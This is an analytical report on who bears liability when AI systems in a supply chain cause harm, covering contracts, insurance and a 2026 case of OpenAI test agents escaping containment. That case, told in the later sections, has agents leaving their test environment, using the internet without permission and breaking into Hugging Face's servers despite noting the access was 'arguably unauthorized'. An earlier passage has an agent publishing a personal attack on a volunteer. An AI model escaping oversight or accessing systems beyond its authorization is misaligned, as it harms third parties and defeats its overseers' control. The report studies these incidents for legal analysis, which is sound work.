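One of the three laws, New York City's Local Law 144, requires employers to obtain a yearly bias audit of their automated hiring tools and publish a summary. It places no duties on the vendors, who hold much of the information an audit needs and can refuse to take part by citing trade secrets. Sharma and Molamohammadi cite earlier research in which only 5 percent of employers had posted the reports, though this figure may exaggerate the evasion because employers that use no such tool have nothing to post. A separate analysis of 116 audits found missing demographic data and unsuitable measures.

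In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that some arrangements of people, firms and AI systems make accountability impossible "regardless of effort", a condition they call constitutive unaccountability. They selected 15 papers from a search of one database and reanalyzed 27 interviews with AI professionals that they had conducted for a broader project. Thirteen of the interviewees had technical backgrounds, seven had legal ones, and seven worked on the social side of AI. They sorted 315 passages from the papers and 248 from the interviews into 20 themes, which they grouped into nine categories.

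| Category in the framework | What it means | Passages in 15 papers | Passages in 27 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor network dynamics | Many people or firms share the work, or a powerful firm escapes the rules | 69 | 55 |
| Systemic ambiguity | Nobody can explain a result or trace its cause | 68 | 26 |
| Accountability displacement | Blame moves to someone else or to the AI | 41 | 33 |
| Moral incapacity | The AI cannot understand punishment | 29 | 12 |
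| Ideological rationalization | Companies present AI as inevitable or ungovernable | 27 | 4 |
| Economic-driven prioritization | Profit or speed comes first | 23 | 20 |
| Temporal rationalization | Systems act or change too fast for oversight | 21 | 19 |
| Sanction incapacity | Nobody can sue or punish the AI | 19 | 21 |
| Regulatory gap | Rules are unclear, or practitioners don't know them | 18 | 58 |

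These figures count passages and do not show how many people held a view, since a paper or interviewee that made the same point five times could count five times. One researcher coded all the interviews, though the others reviewed the results. The framework also cites Widder and Nafus to support two categories, so it is not wholly independent evidence. The theme closest to the supply chain, gaps between organizations, accounts for 24 passages in each set.

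The word "constitutive" overstates the study's findings, since Nguyen and colleagues write that existing measures or new rules could resolve most of the conditions. No reform can make an AI system experience punishment or remorse, and for such cases they suggest making people liable regardless of fault. This fits the weaker version of Beck's thesis, in which the rules fail until somebody changes them.

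They also turned the themes into 20 questions, applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and detected 17 of the 20 conditions. In one incident, an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its contribution to a programming library. For more than a week, nobody could identify the person operating it. The researchers acknowledge that they chose an unusually autonomous system, which may partly explain the high score.

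### Experiments on shifting responsibility

Unlike interviews, controlled experiments can establish that dividing up a task causes people to take less responsibility for it, though only for small tasks. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four. The first player could divide 20 points equally, or give 9 each to the first and second players and 1 each to the other two. In the main version, the first player could also leave the choice to the second. One of the two potential losers could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the others.

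First players who chose the unfair split themselves received an average penalty of 4.27 points. If they delegated and the second player chose the same split, the first player's penalty was 1.31 points and the second player's was 3.96. When punishment was possible, 56 percent of first players delegated, compared with 17 percent when it was not. In a different group, first players could delegate to a die instead of a person. Their penalty for an unfair result was 2.98 points if they delegated and 4.64 if they chose it directly. Delegating to a person therefore reduced the first player's penalty more than delegating to a die did. The experiment measured how much other people blamed first players, not how responsible those players felt.

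Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, tested what people do when they think their own choice may not matter. In their main experiment, 252 subjects, mostly undergraduates, chose between receiving €10 and saving a mouse from being gassed. Some decided alone about one mouse. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and if even one member took the money, eight mice died. A significantly larger share of people took the money in groups, and those who thought their choice less likely to be decisive were more willing to take it. (The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise all have died, as subjects learned afterward.)

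All the mice in the group condition died, in large part because one person taking the money was enough to kill them all. Even if only 30 percent of people would take the money, a group of eight would save its mice just 6 percent of the time. In a supply chain, by contrast, one careful firm may be enough to prevent an accident. The seller in the waterworks case could have done so by capping the dose, whatever the others did, but it might have been tempted to assume that someone else had already checked.

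Delegating to a machine can also make it easier to cheat. In Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues' *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), participants reported die rolls and had a financial incentive to lie. PsyPost's *People are more likely to act dishonestly when delegating tasks to AI* reports that about 95 percent were honest when they reported the numbers themselves, but only about 75 percent were honest when they had to give a machine explicit rules for what to report. A third group set a dial between accuracy and profit, which let them ask for profit without spelling out a lie. Dishonesty in that group rose to 88 percent, according to Scientific American.

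Köbis and colleagues found that participants giving instructions in ordinary language did not always request more cheating from machines than from other people. But language models were far more likely than people to carry out fully dishonest instructions. Specific prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

All three experiments tested individuals in small tasks, not firms facing catastrophes. Firms have lawyers, safety staff and reputations to protect, any of which could strengthen or weaken these effects. The subjects also knew what harm or dishonesty they were choosing, whereas the firms in the waterworks case did not see the danger. The experiments are therefore better evidence about shifting blame for a known harm than about failing to notice one.

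### Whether divided knowledge makes catastrophes likelier

The research gives good reason to believe that firms hold different pieces of the relevant knowledge, and that people often feel or act less responsible when they share a task with others. It is an inference that this makes catastrophes more likely, because none of these studies compared the accident rates of systems built by one firm with those of systems assembled from several firms' products.

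The inference is plausible, because a firm cannot fix a danger that it doesn't know about. But building from parts also has safety benefits. Widder and Nafus cite research suggesting that modular software may need fewer repairs and be easier to fix, and other research that found more errors where many small parts connect. A specialist developer may test a model far better than a waterworks supplier could. If the developer finds a flaw, it can correct hundreds of products at once, although a flaw it misses can reach just as many. Which effect is larger for rare, very severe accidents is unknown.

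### Documentation and incident reports

The usual remedy is for each firm to write down what it knows and pass it on. Developers can publish a model card, a short document describing a model's purpose, test results and known limitations. A datasheet is a similar document for training data. In the waterworks case, one sentence stating that nobody had tested the model with false sensor readings might have prompted the seller to run that test.

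Some of the engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed saw model cards as a chore to complete before releasing code, and their teams gave the work to contractors. Widder and Nafus suggest instead that each firm add what it learns to the same document as the model passes along the chain, and that customers routinely ask for it. Another standard would not help practitioners who do not know about the existing ones or do not use them, a problem that Nguyen and colleagues found in 20 interview passages but in none of the 15 papers.

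Cobbe and colleagues doubt that documenting individual models is enough, because firms also need to know who is connected to whom. They suggest tracking data as it moves between companies and requiring AI suppliers to ask customers who they are and what they intend to do, as banks must. But identity checks and monitoring would reveal only one or two steps of the chain. A firm that doesn't know who will depend on its product also has trouble deciding what to record.

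Incident reports could reveal dangers that nobody had predicted. The European, California and New York rules require developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but other firms using the same model need the warning too. For example, a second city's waterworks could be running the same software with the same kind of sensor.

Wider disclosure is also dangerous, since a full account of how to make a system overdose a city would help an attacker. Security researchers often tell the supplier privately and publish after it has fixed the flaw. That can work for a model on the developer's servers, but if the weights are public, old copies will keep the flaw indefinitely. A regulator could still warn users not to let the model set doses when a sensor reads zero, without publishing a method for causing the failure. Such warnings depend on firms looking for problems, and some may look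 less hard if they fear victims will use the results against them in court.

Without a law that requires disclosure, what a customer learns depends largely on its bargaining power. Hopkins and colleagues note that large business customers can have considerable influence over model suppliers. According to Cobbe and colleagues, smaller customers typically get take-it-or-leave-it contracts. A fine-tuner with $10 million in assets would probably be one of these smaller customers.

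## How contracts, limited liability and insurance decide who pays

Take-it-or-leave-it contracts also determine how the firms in the chain divide a loss among themselves, mainly through four kinds of clause. A disclaimer removes promises about quality that the law would otherwise read into a sale. A liability cap limits how much one side can recover from the other. A use restriction forbids or discourages certain uses. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other side's losses, usually when an outsider sues.

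### What the large suppliers' terms provide

In its May 2025 agreement with business customers, OpenAI promises that its services will broadly match their documentation and otherwise supplies them "as is". Neither side is liable for indirect losses such as lost profits, with a few exceptions, and neither side's total liability can exceed what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The cap does not apply to gross negligence, willful misconduct or indemnities. The January 2026 version keeps the three exceptions to the cap, according to ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026), part of an archive of companies' terms. ConductAtlas had recorded no further change by late October.

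The indemnities in this agreement are lopsided. OpenAI covers customers against claims that its services or their output infringe someone's intellectual property. The customer covers OpenAI against any claim by outsiders related to an application the customer has built. If residents of the poisoned city sued OpenAI over a service built on its model, OpenAI could ask the builder to pay. The clause has no exception for flaws in OpenAI's model, but many American courts enforce an indemnity for a company's own negligence only if the wording is very clear.

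Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which ConductAtlas dates to June 2025, also cap liability at 12 months' fees. The cap covers negligence and strict product liability, even for foreseeable damage, with no exception for gross negligence. But the terms apply only as far as the law permits, and California, whose law governs most of these contracts outside Europe, does not let a company contract out of responsibility for fraud or willful injury. The customer's indemnity is narrower than in OpenAI's agreement, covering claims related to the data that the customer or its users put in and to uses that break Anthropic's rules. A customer that follows the rules might owe nothing when its product injures someone, unless Anthropic could persuade an arbitrator that the claim was "related to" an input. That argument has some chance of succeeding because a model produces output only in response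 to inputs.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has the broadest indemnity of the three. Under its June 2026 customer agreement, customers must cover AWS against any outsider's claim concerning their use of its services. In its separate terms for AI products, dated May 2026, AWS states that these products are not intended for "hazardous environments or critical systems" whose failure could kill or seriously injure people, and that customers are responsible for any liability from such uses. This would apply to software that doses a city's water. The clause does not clearly ban such uses, so AWS can keep selling to a waterworks supplier that has accepted the liability.

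Google's cloud terms also use the 12-month cap, and they limit liability for free services to $5,000. According to ConductAtlas, they disclaim all warranties as far as the law allows and let Google suspend a customer that does not fix a usage policy violation within 24 hours. Google Cloud gives customers an additional indemnity for a published list of AI products, including its Gemini models. Microsoft's standard customer agreement also caps liability for a subscription at 12 months' fees. Under its product terms, Microsoft's online services are not designed for uses in which a failure could cause death or serious injury, and customers who use them that way must indemnify Microsoft.

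| Supplier | Cap on what the customer can recover | Claims the supplier covers for the customer | Claims the customer covers for the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence, willful misconduct and indemnities | Intellectual property | Anything related to the customer's applications or content, or to forbidden uses |
| Anthropic | 12 months' fees, except for indemnities | Intellectual property | Claims related to inputs or forbidden uses |
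| AWS | 12 months' fees for the service concerned, except for indemnities | Intellectual property | Anything concerning the customer's use |
| Google | 12 months' fees; $5,000 for free services | Intellectual property, for listed AI products | Claims arising from the customer's applications, among others |
| Microsoft | 12 months' fees for a subscription | Intellectual property, for its main AI products | Claims from high-risk uses, among others |

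The suppliers' promises mostly cover copyright, the risk that most worried corporate customers when these products appeared. None of the five gives customers a standard indemnity for deaths or injuries that a model causes. Even the copyright promise can lapse when a customer changes the model. AWS, for example, withdraws it if the infringement would not have happened without the customer's fine-tuning.

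Customers who buy through an intermediary may have to accept two sets of terms. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* explains that other companies' models on its platform may come with the seller's own license. For example, Anthropic's terms govern one way of using its Claude models through Amazon, while Amazon sends the bill. If the model fails, the customer may first have to work out which supplier's contract applies.

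Terms like these are normal in the industry. In figures from March 2025, the contract-rating firm TermScout and Stanford University's CodeX center found that 88 percent of AI vendors capped their own liability, 33 percent offered an intellectual-property indemnity and only 17 percent promised that the product would match its documentation. OpenAI is more generous than most on that last point. ConductAtlas found clauses of the same type as OpenAI's exceptions on 281 of the 343 platforms it tracks, but that count is less informative because the category is broad enough to include a general disclaimer by the retailer Target. Both sources cover standard terms, and a bank or government that spends heavily can often negotiate better ones.

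The caps make sense, but only when the customer understands the model's weaknesses and can pay for the harm. A developer that earns $2 million from a customer can't see everything the customer does with the model, and if it accepted unlimited liability for every customer, it would have to charge all of them for the most dangerous uses. The customer knows how it uses the model and can limit that use, but it often doesn't understand the model's weaknesses.

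The same division of responsibility now applies to AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision. OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, make users responsible for the actions agents take on their behalf and for providing suitable oversight.

### What an injured outsider can collect

A contract binds the parties who agreed to it. The residents of a poisoned city never accepted OpenAI's or Amazon's terms, so a liability cap in those terms cannot reduce what a court awards them, though it can still affect how much they receive.

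Suppose a deployer has $50 million in assets and pays a developer $2 million a year for a model, under a contract that caps the developer's liability at one year's fees. A flaw in the model makes the deployer's product fail, and outsiders lose $500 million. They sue the deployer, win, and collect its $50 million. The deployer can recover at most $2 million from the developer, and even if all of that reaches the victims, $448 million remains unpaid. The deployer may not recover even the $2 million, because these contracts usually exclude indirect losses, and the developer would argue that damages owed to outsiders are indirect.

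The victims can recover the rest only if they have a claim against the developer. If they do, the contract gives the developer little protection. An indemnity may entitle it to recover everything it pays them from the deployer, but the deployer has nothing left to pay with.

If a smaller accident cost outsiders $10 million and they recovered it from the developer, the deployer could afford to reimburse the full amount under the same indemnity, even though the flaw was in the model. These contracts can therefore shift almost all of an ordinary loss to the deployer, but a catastrophic loss only up to what the deployer is worth. Some American bills would void terms that shift liability in this way, which would matter most for losses the deployer can afford.

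The contracts also affect what victims can find out. OpenAI and Anthropic both require customers to resolve disputes through binding arbitration, which is usually private. If a deployer and a developer went to arbitration over which of them caused a disaster, the people it injured might never see the logs and test results used as evidence. Both contracts allow the parties to disclose confidential information when the law requires it, so a court could still order a company to hand over its records, but the victims would first have to know what to ask for.

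### The judgment-proof problem

A firm that can't pay for a disaster has less reason to prevent one. The American economist Steven Shavell set out the argument in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). No court can collect more than a firm owns, so a loss of 20 times its assets costs it the same as a loss that exactly bankrupts it. If the firm considers only the damages it expects to pay, and would be liable for any accident, a precaution is worth its cost when:

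cost of the precaution < fall in the probability of disaster × the smaller of the loss and the firm's assets

For society as a whole, the full loss replaces the last term.

Suppose $20 million a year of extra testing would cut the yearly chance of a $200 billion disaster from 0.1 percent to 0.05 percent. Expected losses would fall by 0.0005 × $200 billion, or $100 million a year, five times the cost of the tests. But if the developer is worth $10 billion, the damages it expects to pay fall by only 0.0005 × $10 billion, or $5 million a year. The tests would cost it $15 million a year more than they save. It would need more than $40 billion in assets for the tests to save it money.

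The calculation assumes that victims always win. If they could prove their case only half the time, the firm would save $2.5 million and the break-even point would rise to $80 billion. Difficulty of proof and lack of assets therefore compound each other.

Shavell also found that negligence can give a poorly funded firm better incentives than strict liability. Under strict liability, the developer in the example still has to pay for accidents that happen despite the tests. Under negligence, it owes nothing for those accidents if a court considers the tests sufficient. Running the tests then removes its whole expected payment of $10 million a year (0.001 × $10 billion) instead of half of it. This is still less than the $20 million cost of the tests, but the break-even point drops from $40 billion to $20 billion. The advantage disappears if courts can't tell which precautions a careful developer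 would have taken.

The economist Randolph Beard noted an opposite effect in 1990. Some of the money a firm spends on safety would otherwise go to its victims in bankruptcy, so safety costs the firm slightly less than it seems to. At the low odds in the example, the discount is about $10,000 a year, far too small to change the decision.

The formula leaves out other reasons companies have to be careful. A disaster can destroy a firm's reputation, end its managers' careers and lead to criminal charges or a ban on its products. Many people at AI companies also want very much to avoid killing anyone. Shavell's argument shows that damages alone give a small firm too little incentive to be careful, but the firm may still be careful for these other reasons.

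The argument applies most strongly to fine-tuners. The fine-tuner in the waterworks case has $10 million in assets, so a precaution that halved the same 0.1 percent risk would save it $5,000 a year in expected damages, enough to pay for perhaps a few days of an engineer's time.

### Company structure

A rich company can limit what it stands to lose by operating through a subsidiary. The law treats the two as separate, so people the subsidiary injures can normally collect only from it. Suppose the $10 billion developer moves its riskiest product into a subsidiary with $100 million. The extra testing now saves the group $50,000 a year in expected damages instead of $5 million, although the risk to the public is the same.

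Courts occasionally ignore the legal separation between a parent company and its subsidiary, for example when the parent treated the subsidiary's money as its own or left the subsidiary with hardly any. Victims may do better by showing that the parent itself was careless, which is easier when the parent's own staff trained and tested the model. The relationship between parent and subsidiary became a central issue after the Bhopal disaster.

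AI suppliers' contracts already divide obligations to customers among companies in the same corporate group. Customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Britain contract with Anthropic's Irish subsidiary, and all others contract with its American parent. AWS specifies that only the company assigned to a customer's account owes that customer anything. AWS may also transfer the contract to an affiliate without the customer's consent, which releases the original company from its obligations.

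International businesses commonly organize themselves this way for tax and regulatory reasons. The clauses restrict customers' claims under the contract, and they are not evidence of a plan to escape disaster claims. Injured outsiders can still sue whichever company in the group was at fault, if they can identify it.

A contract can therefore shift a loss among the firms in the chain, but it cannot extinguish an outsider's claim. Using a subsidiary comes much closer to doing that, because the claim survives but the subsidiary may have almost no assets to pay it.

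### How large the developers are

The largest developers are much richer than the $10 billion firm in the example. Microsoft made a profit of about $102 billion in the year to June 2025, and Google's parent, Alphabet, made about $100 billion in 2024. Either could pay a $200 billion judgment over a few years, though with difficulty. OpenAI was losing money when investors valued it at $500 billion in an October 2025 share sale.

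A company can be valuable enough to have good reason to prevent a disaster and still be unable to compensate the victims. OpenAI's owners would lose the whole $500 billion if a disaster bankrupted the company, so by Shavell's formula they should be willing to pay for the $20 million of tests. But the valuation mostly reflects hopes for future profits, which a disaster of that size could wipe out. The victims would be left with computers, cash, contracts and a model that people might no longer want to use.

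No company could pay for the damage from a large enough disaster. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. If an AI system helped someone start a comparable pandemic, it would make little difference to most of the victims whether its developer was worth $10 billion or $1 trillion.

The companies warn investors about some of this in their securities filings. Amazon cautions in its annual reports, in a passage on the products it makes and sells, that its liability insurance may prove inadequate or become unavailable on reasonable terms. Microsoft lists liability from developing and using AI among its risks, and has long warned that the limits on liability in its license agreements might not survive a legal challenge. These warnings are weak evidence of what executives expect, since companies list even remote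 risks, partly to protect themselves from shareholders' lawsuits. Still, neither company tells its investors that contracts and insurance fully protect it from liability.

### Insurers exclude AI and sell cover for it

Liability insurance could cover part of the shortfall. If the deployer with $50 million in assets had a $100 million policy, the outsiders who lost $500 million could collect $150 million. If the policy excluded the accident, they could collect only $50 million. The deployer would be bankrupt in either case, so the exclusion would hurt the outsiders more than the deployer.

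Older insurance policies usually don't mention AI. An older general liability policy may therefore cover injury or property damage caused by AI, even though the insurer neither meant to take on that risk nor charged for it. Insurers call this "silent" cover. *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, from the law firm Fenwick, discusses whether it is ending.

Several American insurers began to remove cover for AI liabilities in 2025. W. R. Berkley drafted what it called an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect directors, professionals and managers of benefit plans. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and Berkley had sought regulators' permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities, though AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusion at that time. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced exclusions for generative AI that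 insurers can choose to add to a customer's general liability policy from January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury and property damage as well as for harms such as defamation.

The trade press reported in August 2026 that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risk (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). By November, exclusions were spreading through general liability and professional liability policies, and most policyholders had not checked theirs, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). But a think-tank report found a divided market with no clear standard, in which most insurers' policies still did not mention AI (covered in Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*).

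Some of the people warning about AI exclusions have a commercial interest in the issue. Erin Kenneally, whose new company offers insurers evidence for pricing AI risk, told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, that insurers were removing AI cover from policies faster than they were adding it. She also said that standard cybersecurity controls had not helped in 92 percent of AI incidents. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, told Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty". Brokers earn money by arranging cover, so he has a reason to prefer narrower exclusions, but he is probably right about the confusion.

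Many disputes over coverage will concern what counts as an AI loss. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, anticipates disputes over the new exclusions now that AI is part of nearly every kind of commercial work. In the waterworks case, a sensor failed, a model chose the dose and no person checked it. An insurer with an AI exclusion would argue the deaths arose out of the model's decision, while the seller would blame the sensor. American courts tend to read "arising out of" broadly, but they also tend to interpret exclusions in the policyholder's favor, so the result is hard to predict.

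To recover damages from the developer, the victims would have to prove that its model caused the deaths. Proving this would also give the seller's insurer its best reason not to pay.

### Specialist cover and its limits

Companies can also buy insurance written specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company, began selling policies backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London in 2025, covering losses such as those from a chatbot's mistakes. Testudo also specializes in AI insurance. With these policies, a business no longer has to guess whether an older policy covers AI. An insurer that inspects a system before covering it may also discover problems that the buyer missed.

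The insurance on offer is small compared with the losses from a catastrophe. Specialist policies have typically had limits in the millions or tens of millions of dollars. In the $500 million example, a $25 million policy would raise what victims could collect from $50 million to $75 million. OpenAI has obtained more, but the *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that the company's cover for new AI risks was at most $300 million, and one of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was much lower. A $300 million policy would cover 0.15 percent of a $200 billion loss.

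Insurers mainly fear many losses at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in November 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an error by one AI supplier that led to 1,000 or 10,000 claims. Ordinary insurance depends on losses being fairly independent, so that premiums from the many customers who have no accident pay for the few who do. Failures in hundreds of products built on the same model may not be independent in the way that house fires in different cities are.

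### Whether this is uncertainty or a new market

One interpretation of the exclusions, following Beck, is that insurers are refusing to cover a danger they cannot calculate. They have little record of large AI losses on which to base a price, models change every few months, and a single flaw can affect thousands of policyholders. The exclusions suggest that some insurers are unwilling to gamble on a premium for a risk they can't estimate.

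The other interpretation is that insurers are moving AI from general policies, which cover it by accident, to separate policies they can charge for. They did this with cyberattacks. American insurers introduced standard exclusions for data breaches in general liability policies in 2014, and by 2024 companies worldwide were paying roughly $15 billion a year for separate cyber insurance. The exclusions came before most of that growth and helped create demand for cyber policies. Insurers may do the same with AI, although the new policies can have gaps of their own. Phillips (2026), in *Viewpoint*, already sees a blind spot about AI in the cyber insurance industry.

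The cyber insurance market grew large by covering the usual losses and limiting its exposure to the worst ones. Since 2023, for example, Lloyd's has required its underwriters to exclude the most destructive state-backed attacks from stand-alone cyber policies. If AI insurance develops in the same way, a business will easily find cover for a chatbot that misquotes a price, but if a city is poisoned, there may be very little insurance to compensate the victims. The optimistic interpretation would then be right about common accidents, but Beck's would be closer to the truth about catastrophes.

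Low limits could also reflect weak demand, since Shavell's argument implies that few firms would want to buy enough cover, so they are not conclusive proof that insurers find catastrophe incalculable. The $10 billion developer from the earlier example faces a 0.1 percent yearly chance of a $200 billion loss. Even an insurer that knew the odds exactly would have to charge at least $200 million a year (0.001 × $200 billion) for full cover. Without insurance, the developer expects to pay only $10 million a year, because it can't lose more than it has. The other $190 million of the premium would protect its victims. A firm that cares only about its own finances will not buy such a policy voluntarily, which is the economic case for making insurance compulsory or arranging a common pool.

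## Why intent, fault and cause are hard to prove

Liability insurance, compulsory or not, pays only when someone is liable. To win an ordinary negligence case, a victim must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it by acting carelessly, and so caused a kind of loss the law compensates. Criminal statutes, and civil claims based on them, usually require proof of a state of mind such as intent or knowledge. Two safety tests that went wrong in July 2026 and a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide show how AI complicates these requirements.

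### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could exploit software weaknesses. The models got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems, apparently to look for the answers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this on July 21. It said the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, and that it had made them less likely to refuse hacking tasks so that it could measure their full ability. A week later, it said the unreleased model was a research prototype that it had never meant to release.

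Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) had already disclosed the intrusion on July 16, without naming a culprit. The company reported that the intruders had accessed some internal datasets and credentials, but it found no tampering with the models it hosts for the public. It later determined that they had reached five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organizations that its agents entered their systems.

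Most of the dates below come from *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a longer account that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent communicating with others and using the internet without permission |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage; it makes repairs and then resumes the tests |
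| July 11 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its own agents to the intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells Hugging Face and the public |

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI or Hugging Face noticed the problem first. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, states that by OpenAI's own account, it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. In the August account, OpenAI's own alert came first. The difference could matter in court, since a company that discovers its own mistake looks more careful than one that hears of it from the victim. Even in OpenAI's version, eight days passed between the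 break-in and the company's first steps to stop the tests.

### Whether a company can intend what its model does

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US hacking statute, makes it a crime to access a computer intentionally without authorization, and it lets victims sue over some violations. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), lawyers at Ballard Spahr, argue that a company in OpenAI's position could be liable under a provision on reckless damage. They say it was arguably reckless to run a model with strong hacking abilities, with its safeguards off, in an environment that had any link to the outside.

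The provision is hard to apply because it requires that a person "intentionally accesses" a computer, even though the damage that follows need only be caused recklessly. Nothing published so far suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted its models to enter Hugging Face.

Cohen and colleagues rely on two precedents. In 1991, an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers. In 2021, a federal court allowed a claim against Porsche over a remote software update that had unintentionally damaged a car. But Morris and Porsche both deliberately sent code to other people's machines, whereas OpenAI was trying to contain its models, so the precedents help a prosecutor less than Cohen and colleagues suggest. They acknowledge that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system carries out the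 intrusion.

A court could instead look for intent in the model. OpenAI has published fragments of the agents' written reasoning, including "This is arguably unauthorized." If an employee had written that while breaking into another company's servers to benefit their employer, a court could often treat that knowledge as the employer's. But a model is neither an employee nor a legal person, and the statute has no rule for what a model's reasoning proves about the company that runs it.

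Victims can't sue under this statute for negligent software design either. A June 2026 executive order directs prosecutors to prioritize hacking with AI, but it cannot remove the intent requirement. In *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that the basic offense under Britain's Computer Misuse Act also requires intent to gain unauthorized access, and asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing such an AI system should be a crime.

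### Negligence and the kind of loss that counts

Negligence does not require intent, and much of the evidence that OpenAI was careless comes from its August account. One team saw warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not understand the significance of those signs. OpenAI already had software that checks models' reasoning for misbehavior but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version of the software it was using by August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in.

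OpenAI had a legitimate reason to switch off some safeguards, since it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. Monitoring would not have spoiled that measurement, so a jury might find the lack of monitoring harder to excuse. The company could reply that it had tested the environment beforehand and that the agents got out through flaws nobody knew about.

The missed warning is an example of the problem of many hands within a single company, which negligence law handles well. An employer is generally liable for the carelessness of all its employees at work, so Hugging Face would not have to show which team should have warned which.

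Duty is the weaker part of the claim. Negligence law mainly protects people from injury and property damage, and only in narrow circumstances from purely financial loss. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan describes a similar case, in which a model repeatedly enters someone's database and damages nothing, but forces the owner to spend heavily on understanding the threat. He concludes that existing tort law offers the owner no remedy. Hugging Face could argue that agents running commands on dozens of its servers interfered with its property, but if its main losses were the costs of investigation and repair, it might recover little.

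The gap could matter in an economic catastrophe. If a model under test froze a country's payment systems for a week, businesses could lose billions of dollars even though no one was injured and no machine was broken. The gap would not affect a disaster that killed people, because the duty to avoid careless physical injury is well established.

### A model that nobody sold

Product liability sometimes lets victims recover damages without proving carelessness, but it applies to businesses that sell or distribute products, and OpenAI's prototype never left the company. OpenAI does offer GPT-5.6 Sol to customers, but the test used OpenAI's own copies. Ramakrishnan lists internal use, model theft and many open-source releases among the situations that product liability does not cover. State courts have also not settled whether software is a product.

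A developer often tests its most capable model internally for months before selling it, if it sells it at all. Product liability therefore does not cover some of the models most likely to cause a catastrophe during this period, when they may have fewer safeguards than any version sold to customers.

### The lawsuits over the intrusion

Three lawsuits had followed by December 2026, all in San Francisco, but Hugging Face had brought none of them. Firms that work together have commercial reasons to avoid court. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI also gave Hugging Face access to its restricted cybersecurity program.

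The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology was the first to sue OpenAI, on September 29. It relies on California's computer crime law, which covers anyone who "knowingly and without permission" accesses a system or causes someone to access it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), the complaint also invokes a state law, in force since January, that bars defendants from arguing that their AI "autonomously caused the harm." That law removes one defense, but it does not prove that OpenAI knew about the access. Defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability. The law also refers to harm suffered by the plaintiff, and the nonprofit itself was not hacked. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit."

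On November 12, four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI business under California's Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) seeks court orders, not compensation. Four days later, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI under the same law and for public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with rights the public shares.

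The claims Bonta chose avoid most of the obstacles. The state does not need to prove that OpenAI intended to hack anyone or that Hugging Face suffered a particular kind of loss. Public nuisance law has also made causation easier to prove in California. In a lead paint case that settled for $305 million in 2019, local governments did not have to show whose paint was in which house.

But the remedies would do little for the victims. The state wants an injunction, the surrender of profits, restitution, and $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI defendants. If a court counted one violation for each of the 80 alleged losses of control, the penalty would be $400,000 for the two defendants together. California courts have sometimes counted a violation for every person a company misled, which could make the penalty far larger, but civil penalties go to public bodies.

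OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published.

### Evidence in the defendant's hands

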